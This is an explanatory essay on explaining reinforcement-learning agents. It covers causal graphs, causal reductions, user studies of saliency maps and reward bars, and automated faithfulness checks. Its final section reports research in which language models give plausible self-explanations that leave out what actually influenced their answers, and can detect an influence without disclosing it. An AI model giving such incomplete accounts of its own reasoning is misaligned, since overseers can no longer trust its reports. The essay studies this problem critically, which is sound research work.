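A missing arrow in a learned graph can indicate what the agent has not explored, but it does not prove that there is no causal link. In a StarCraft task where the agent earns a point for every marine it trains, the graph correctly showed that supply depots are useful because they allow the agent to build barracks and support more marines. But it had no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having hardly explored building more workers.

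The missing arrow could help to explain why the agent neglected workers. Its policy trained partly on games that the learned model simulated, and in a model without that arrow, extra workers bring in no extra money.

In Lunar Lander, the graph contained no cause of the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues infer that resting "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy". But they fitted this model after training, and a missing arrow shows only that the records contained too few informative cases. A delivery robot that avoided every breakage would also leave no records of breakages, even though it chose its route to avoid them.

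Yu and colleagues also used their model to train agents in four tasks. These agents did nearly as well as agents trained with denser, unreadable models, and in two of the tasks they learned significantly faster than agents trained without a model. Yu and colleagues argue that using the same model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful. This is a good argument about how the policy was learned, but the trained policy network picks its actions without using the model.

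### Effects between variables that experts choose

Labelling arrows with actions can be uninformative in a game with many units. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, which is always present when the units attack because attacking is all they can do. Their system, CausalXRL, instead looks for effects between strategic variables. For the strategy game MicroRTS, experts chose the number of units of each type on each side as the variables.

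The algorithm works as follows:

1. Replay the trained agent's games and record the variables whenever one of them changes.
2. Calculate how much each variable changes from one record to the next, and rescale numerical variables so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
3. For each pair of variables j and i, fit a model f that predicts the change in i from j and all the other variables. This model adds up the predictions of many small regression trees.
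4. For each recorded situation, calculate the effect f(j = 1, others as recorded) − f(j = 0, others as recorded).
5. Draw an arrow from j to i if at least 97.5% of these effects have the same sign.

This produces a global graph of the agent's play. To make a local graph of one situation, the system repeats the calculation for that situation only and labels each arrow with the size of the effect. With 14 variables, the global graph took half a second, while two standard methods that use independence tests took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds.

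The threshold affects which arrows appear. When Zhang and colleagues widened the required interval from 95% to 99%, three arrows disappeared from the global graph. Two of them were the arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units, which the paper uses to illustrate a trade-off in production.

To test whether the graphs match the agent's behaviour, the team used the local graph's arrows into the action to predict what the agent would do. The table shows accuracy, with the F1 score, which also takes false alarms and misses into account, in brackets:

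| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4 | 88.5% (90.0%) | 94.1% (94.6%) | 91.4% (91.6%) |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% (80.2%) | 85.1% (84.7%) | 88.7% (86.6%) |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% (81.1%) | 88.3% (88.4%) | 90.2% (90.7%) |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% (74.5%) | 80.3% (82.2%) | 86.0% (85.9%) |

A plain decision tree with no causal graph does better than CausalXRL in Cart Pole. CausalXRL wins the other three tasks by 2 to 6 points, but the graph may not be the reason. CausalXRL predicts with sums of many trees, which would often beat a single tree anyway. A natural control would be to apply the same sums of trees directly to the state, without a graph. The test also left out every moment when the local graph had no arrow into the action.

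Zhang and colleagues then recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. The experts answered questions about what would happen next, some with local graphs and some with earlier game states and Shapley-based feature scores. They answered 8 out of 8 correctly with the graphs and 4 out of 8 without them.

At least one question suited the graphs very well, because an expert can answer it by following the arrows. It asked which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the local graphs at 4.63 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for sufficient information. The global graphs got 4.50, 4.00 and 3.75. One expert needed help to see that two negative arrows between the same units meant a trade-off rather than a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory,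 which seems right given 16 answers.

### Learning the variables too

All these methods need somebody to name the variables that matter. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let an algorithm construct the important variable from the raw records. They run a trained agent and add a small random shift to each of its actions, so that every episode becomes a small experiment. Then they look for a single number Z, calculated from all the states and actions in the episode, that explains the total reward Y through a simple model:

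Y = αZ + constant + noise

A second function turns the whole set of shifts into one shift of Z. The two functions must satisfy interventional consistency, which means that shifting the actions in the detailed system and then summarising what happens gives the same result as summarising the shifts first and applying them to the simple model.

Suppose the delivery robot also controls its speed, and its route has a dry stretch followed by a wet one. Each extra unit of speed on the wet stretch loses 4 points through breakages, and speed on the dry stretch makes no difference. Here are two candidates for Z, both with α = −4:

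| Extra speed (dry, wet) | Actual change in return | Z = speed on wet stretch | Z = average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0, 1 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| 1, 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Speed on the wet stretch is consistent. Average speed gives the right answer when both speeds change together, but it isn't consistent. The two predicted distributions rarely agree perfectly in real systems, so the algorithm minimises their average difference over many random shifts.

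If several summaries were equally consistent, the choice of explanation would be arbitrary. Kekić and colleagues proved that an exactly consistent summary is unique, apart from its scale and zero point. We could measure the robot's speed in different units, for example, but we couldn't replace it with something else. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Noise is simply added to the effects of the other variables, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
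- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as is true of the normal distribution.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- The summary is consistent for every possible shift of every state and action.

The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments with agents, which don't meet the last condition because the team shifted only actions and the summaries were approximate. A second theorem shows that exact summaries exist for a particular family of systems, and the algorithm found the known answer in ten random systems from that family.

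To keep Z readable, the method builds it as a sum of contributions from each variable at each time. People can then see on a heat map, for example, that a certain arm position at a certain moment goes with a high reward.

The first task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. One policy received more reward when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so the bias must come from the policy. For a second policy, the map of shifts indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would increase the reward. Recordings showed that this was because the policy sometimes let the balanced pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then pushed it all the way round to recover.

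The other task was simulated table tennis with a robot arm that uses artificial muscles. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net were harder to return. When the team checked this against 400 misses, more balls had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner.

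Shifting the robot's actions can't change a ball's flight before the robot hits it, so the finding about difficult balls, unlike the finding about the arm, rests on ordinary variation between launches. It is probably still causal, since nothing suggests that the launcher responds to the robot. An engineer could use both findings to improve training, but they explain why the robot wins or loses points, not why its policy sometimes makes it swing too early.

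### From the model to the agent

A correct model of the environment reveals little about how an agent chooses. Suppose a robot picks its corridor by tossing a coin. Its trips would provide excellent data for an action influence model, which would correctly show that a wet floor in the short corridor causes parcels to break. If the robot took the long corridor on a wet day, the system would generate the explanation that this corridor was more desirable because the goal is to deliver parcels intact. That explanation would describe the building accurately, but the robot would have taken the long corridor only because of the coin toss.

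We can test such explanations by creating the counterfactual state. In the StarCraft example, the explanation implies that the agent would have built barracks with 3 depots. An analyst can start the game with 3 depots and watch, but Madumal and colleagues report no such test. Their prediction scores are weaker evidence, because a wrong model of an agent can also predict ordinary play well. In Déletang and colleagues' usual mazes, for instance, the hypothesis that the agent follows the pill correctly predicts nearly every run, even though the agent actually follows the floor.

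CausalXRL's graphs represent the agent more directly when they include its action as a variable. But Zhang and colleagues describe them as surrogates of the policy's behaviour, which should match recorded play but don't recover the agent's internal reasoning. In the MicroRTS graph, the arrows connect numbers of units, so they combine the effects of the agent's choices, the rules of the game and the opponent's habits. More barracks lead to more light units partly because only barracks can produce them, and partly because this agent chooses to produce them. To learn about the agent, an analyst needs to separate these two causes, for example by giving a different policy the same barracks.

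The arrows can also be wrong about the environment if the records leave out a common cause. For example, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give aggressive treatment to the patients they sense are most ill. These patients do badly anyway, so the records make the treatment look harmful even if it helps.

The delivery robot can produce the same illusion. Suppose the floor is wet on half of all days and the robot takes the short corridor only when it is dry. If the analyst's records don't include the floor, the average return for each route is:

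| Route | Average in the records | Average if we always force this route |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 |
| Long | 6 | 6 |

Forcing the robot to take the short corridor every day would lower its average return from 7 to 5, but the analyst would conclude that the short corridor is better and that the robot makes a mistake every time it goes the long way.

Hidden common causes are less of a problem in records of an agent's own play than in records of doctors, because the agent can respond only to what it receives or remembers, and an analyst can save all of that. But replacing the full observation with a short list of readable variables can hide common causes again. Zhang and colleagues assume that their list includes every relevant variable, but in MicroRTS it includes the numbers of units and not their positions. An enemy army close to the base might lead the agent to train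 more soldiers and also destroy some of its workers, and the graph could then show the soldiers reducing the number of workers. They do guard against one common cause by including the time in the game, since many numbers rise and fall together as a game goes on.

Random shifts like those of Kekić and colleagues avoid the problem for the agent's actions, because no hidden variable can influence a random shift. Random exploration can do the same. If the delivery robot's log marks the trips on which the robot chose its corridor at random, we can average over just those trips and get 5 for the short corridor, even though nobody recorded the floor.

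## Whether explanations are faithful and help people

If a robot tosses a coin at the junction, an explanation of its turn can describe the building correctly but be wrong about why the robot turned that way. People may still believe the explanation, and it may help them. So we need to separate faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what produces the behaviour) from usefulness (whether it helps people do something) and persuasiveness (whether people believe it).

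Take the delivery robot that goes the long way whenever the lobby lights are on, in a building where the lights are on exactly when the floor is wet. A nurse might get any of these explanations:

| Explanation of the long route | Faithful | Predicts ordinary trips | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The floor is wet" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The lobby lights are on" | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A printout of the network's weights | Yes | Not in practice | No |

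The false explanation causes the nurse a problem only when she acts on it, by mopping the floor to speed up a delivery, and the robot takes the long way anyway. A study that tests predictions on ordinary days can't distinguish the first two explanations, and people asked which is more satisfying would probably choose the false one.

### Saliency maps, reward bars or both

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of the 124-person study first reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank must attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies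 take damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

The agent chooses actions by adding up Q-values for six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort. One group of participants saw these values as bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers made the maps by changing whole objects, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. This avoids the blurred images that Atrey and colleagues criticised.

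Participants predicted the agent's target at each of 14 decisions. They saw the explanation only after each prediction, so it could help only with later ones. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions mainly on whether they included four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

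People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers combined groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

The bars helped most clearly by revealing a flaw in the agent. Its Q-values still included the damage it would have done to allies through random exploratory attacks, although it no longer explored. All eight people who noticed this "paranoia" had seen the bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so this would happen by chance only about once in 250 times. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, but the evidence is weak, since only 10 of the 15 who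 mentioned it had seen the maps.

The grades are less informative than they seem. The four ideas were what the designers wanted the agent to do, so a high grade means that a description matches the designers' intentions. The tutorial also introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which revealed much of one of the four ideas.

The explanations helped less consistently with predictions, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. In three cases, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A control participant gave that reason, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the target's health and whether the target was a friend.

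The bars helped in all three situations with an enemy tank. Many people expected the agent to defend its allies from the tank, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. In two other decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The explanations also took effort to use. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). At every decision, the group with both explanations took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each explanation added on its own. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports that this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the two explanations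 would predict (p = 0.015).

However, this group could view saliency maps for several reward bars, up to four times as many maps as the group with maps alone. Some of the extra load may have come from the amount of material and not from combining two kinds of explanation. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand. This seems sensible, since at four of the decisions at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

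### Naming the agent's goal

Someone may predict an agent's moves without knowing what it is trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, therefore asked people to name the goal. They trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while a pill makes it edible.
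- **Survive:** +0.5 for each time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each time step alive, so the best strategy is to die quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose among the four goals. Each person answered four of these questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would get 25% right.

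| Method | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

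Only with the videos did people identify all four goals clearly better than by guessing, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The reward forecasts, from the same team's method for predicting rewards step by step, helped mainly with losing a life. That is the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign, and 50.5% did. Accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance.

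From the sentences about the next action, people identified the survival goal correctly 46.5% of the time. They would have been right about 36% of the time even if the sentences had contained no information, because they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers about these sentences. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a given goal differ from those the networks rely on.

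Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. This table shows how often they were right at each level, leaving out "very unconfident", which had at most 16 answers per method:

| Confidence | Videos | Reward forecasts | Action sentences | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident | 31.2% | 30.6% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| Neutral | 48.9% | 32.6% | 28.7% | 25.2% |
| Confident | 55.9% | 36.9% | 29.7% | 23.8% |
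| Very confident | 60.3% | 35.5% | 20.8% | 24.4% |

For the videos, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well. For the action sentences, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but about 28% of those answers were correct. In the figures Towers and colleagues report for this method, accuracy was almost flat across the three middle confidence levels and dropped only at the extremes, which had 9 and 48 answers. They nevertheless write that accuracy fell with every step up in confidence.

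People's overall ratings were no better a guide to which explanations worked. When participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the goal, they gave the videos 3.56 out of 5 and the action sentences 3.50, although they were right almost twice as often with the videos. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest rating, 3.01, even though these came second in accuracy. High ratings, such as those for the pictures in the 70-person kitchen study, are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

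Towers and colleagues say that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that next time they would add attention checks and ask more questions per method. More seriously, no participant saw ordinary video of the agent's current play. Someone who watches Ms. Pacman chase ghosts for a few seconds can guess the goal without any explanation method, so the 53% may reflect only the benefit of watching.

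The study also counts the training reward as the correct answer, so for the CoinRun agents that ignored the moved coin, "collect the coin" would count as correct and "move right" as wrong. This is probably less of a problem in Ms. Pacman, where the researchers chose rewards that should lead to visibly different play.

### Why predicting the next action can miss the goal

Most earlier studies of this kind asked people to predict the agent's next action. The 120-person StarCraft study did this, as did *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), in which participants used saliency maps to predict where Pacman would go. The test is easy to run because researchers only have to compare the prediction with what the agent does.

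*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025), a companion proposal, argues that predicting an agent's next action may have little practical value, since agents often need hundreds or thousands of actions to achieve a goal. One action can also serve several goals. A step to the left might take Ms. Pacman towards a dot and away from a ghost, so people could predict it correctly without knowing which reward the agent had trained on. Someone who knows that an agent collects dots may also not know which way it will turn for the next one, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that they misunderstand the goal.

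Gyevnar and Towers compare several questions that researchers could ask instead:

| Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | The answer may be easy to guess, and the explanation can't mention the action |
| What is its overall goal? | Researchers have to train several agents, and the explanation can't state the full goal |
| What is its next sub-goal? | There is no agreed way to determine the true sub-goal |
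| What change in the situation would change its action? | Counterfactual explanations often contain the answer |

For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring how well the team does, how quickly it finishes, and how often its members get in each other's way. They want explanations to have "actionability", meaning that the explanations affect what people do. However, a team can do well without any explanation, so measuring team performance requires a comparison group.

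For causal explanations, the fourth question is probably the best, because it could expose the false explanation of the robot that follows the lights. If asked what would send the robot down the short corridor, the nurse would say "a dry floor", but a test with a dry floor and the lights on would show that she was wrong. These questions require participants, and most researchers don't recruit any. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and others of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

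### Checking explanations against the agent

Researchers can also automate this test. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) have a language model use the explanation to write five predictions. Each prediction includes a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state, and the action the agent should then take. A program makes each change and runs the agent. The explanation's score is the fraction of the five predictions that match what the agent does.

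If the lights-following robot goes the long way on a wet day, the explanation "because the floor is wet" could lead to these tests:

| Change | Predicted route | Robot's actual route |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, lights still on | Short | Long |
| Dry floor, lights off | Short | Short |
| More water, lights still on | Long | Long |

The first test shows that the explanation is false, but the other two would support it. The score therefore depends on which changes the language model proposes.

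The researchers built a benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, around three agents that play Crafter. One gets extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, another for a large inventory, and the third is penalised for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a situation and a user's question. Ten of the questions are about why the agent did something, 11 about what it would do if something changed, ten about counterfactuals (e.g. when it will sleep), and ten about its plans.

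The researchers compared their own method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), with five alternatives:

| System | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Language model that uses tools in a fixed workflow | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same workflow, then general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
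| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Explanation tools hardly made the language models' explanations more faithful, although their style was nearly perfect. FAX also begins with a draft, but then splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and removes or qualifies those it can't settle.

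When both methods started from identical drafts, testing the claims gave scores 0.22 higher than reflection (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). This suggests that the improvement comes from running the agent rather than from giving the language model a second chance to write. But FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same workflow without verification.

FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because it checks claims by editing game states, which is also how the benchmark scores them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a system that makes the same number of extra queries without targeting specific claims. They also warn that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests, and that the score of 0.46 is not the fraction of statements that are true. No people took part, so we don't know whether FAX would help users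 understand the agents better.

The team's second experiment shows how a high score can be misleading. They asked language models to explain systems that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending from tables of data. A language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for chance. Presumably, some answers could be guessed without tools, for example that glucose matters for diabetes. After the researchers removed each system's most important feature and retrained the system, the score without tools fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table (0.68 according to its text), while FAX scored 0.71.

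People can likewise predict what an agent will do from general knowledge of the game, as may have happened in the StarCraft study. Crafter is a better test because the three agents can behave differently in the same situation. But all of these tests change what the agent sees. To test an explanation that cites a stored Q-value or an internal goal, researchers would also have to change something inside the agent.

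### Language models as narrators

A language model that puts the results of an explanation tool into words can add reasons the agent never had. TalkToAgent, the water-tank system by a different Kim and colleagues, has error checks, but they do not cover this problem. One of its language models, the explainer, receives a chart from an explanation tool and background on the tanks, with instructions to relate the two. This makes the explanation easier to follow, but it can also lead the model to fill gaps from its general knowledge.

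One language model, the evaluator, checks whether newly written code for reward components or alternative controllers does what the user asked for, and another, the debugger, suggests corrections. In tests with ten requests for alternative controllers, the debugger substantially reduced the number of failures. But neither model checks the explainer's sentences against the controller's behaviour, and the researchers assessed the explanations only qualitatively.

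In one example, the water in one tank at first moved away from its target level, so a user asked what would happen if the controller did the opposite. In the simulation, doing the opposite helped that tank but made the same problem worse in another, which the explanation attributed to the connections between the tanks. The explanation is probably correct about the tanks, but it doesn't show that the controller had learned to account for these connections.

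Suppose a tool correctly reports that the wet floor influenced the delivery robot's route, and a narrator that uses background information about hospitals writes, "The robot avoided the wet floor to protect the fragile medicine." The tool's result contained nothing about medicine, so the claim about protecting it is unsupported. An engineer could test that claim by replacing the medicine with towels, and remove it if the robot still went the long way.

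### Agents that explain themselves

A language-model agent can explain its own actions without a separate system. But the explanation is another output of the network, and it can be plausible without mentioning what influenced the decision. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to mention such influences. They used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which answered questions instead of acting in a game or controlling a robot.

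In one of their examples, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If this changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the word influenced the answer and the explanation should mention it. Otherwise, the explanation should leave it out. In other tests, they add a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

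The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and otherwise 0. To evaluate the model on a set of questions, the researchers calculate the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Half of the insertions in each set change the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them scores 0. A model that mentions 40 of the 50 insertions that changed the answer and 10 of the 50 that didn't would score 0.6.

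Scores started near zero. After reinforcement learning, Llama reached 0.536 for random words and 0.664 for hints, and Qwen reached 0.404 and 0.607. The best score on question sets the models had not trained on was 0.691.

The researchers also used supervised training to teach the models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but when they explained their answers, they often still failed to mention the influence. So a model may be able to detect an influence without disclosing it. (The paper gives the same two scores for hints, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so somebody may have copied one pair by mistake.)

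The models mostly learned to disclose the kind of influence they had trained on. Llama scored only 0.178 on hints after training on random words. Training on hints did not similarly help it disclose random words, and neither kind of training helped Qwen disclose the other kind of influence. If this holds for agents, a language-model agent could learn to report its user's hints reliably and still leave out other influences.

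Cheah and colleagues also point out that they determined which insertions were influential before training began. The models' answers may have changed during training, so part of the improvement may have come from answers shifting to fit the old labels. The method for detecting mentions is also crude. It looks for forms of the inserted word, so it can miss paraphrases and would presumably count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as a mention.

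Rewarding only correct answers can also make a model's reasoning less faithful in another sense, where a step is faithful if the text the model received supports it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO with such a reward made the reasoning of small models less faithful, even when their answers were correct. The paper proposes rewarding individual steps as well as answers. But a supported step may have had no effect on the answer.

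Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and generates the explanation, "I took the long corridor because the floor is wet." The camera report confirms that the floor is wet, but the instructions also mention that the manager prefers the long corridor. If deleting that remark makes the robot take the short corridor, the remark was a cause of the original route, and the explanation left it out.
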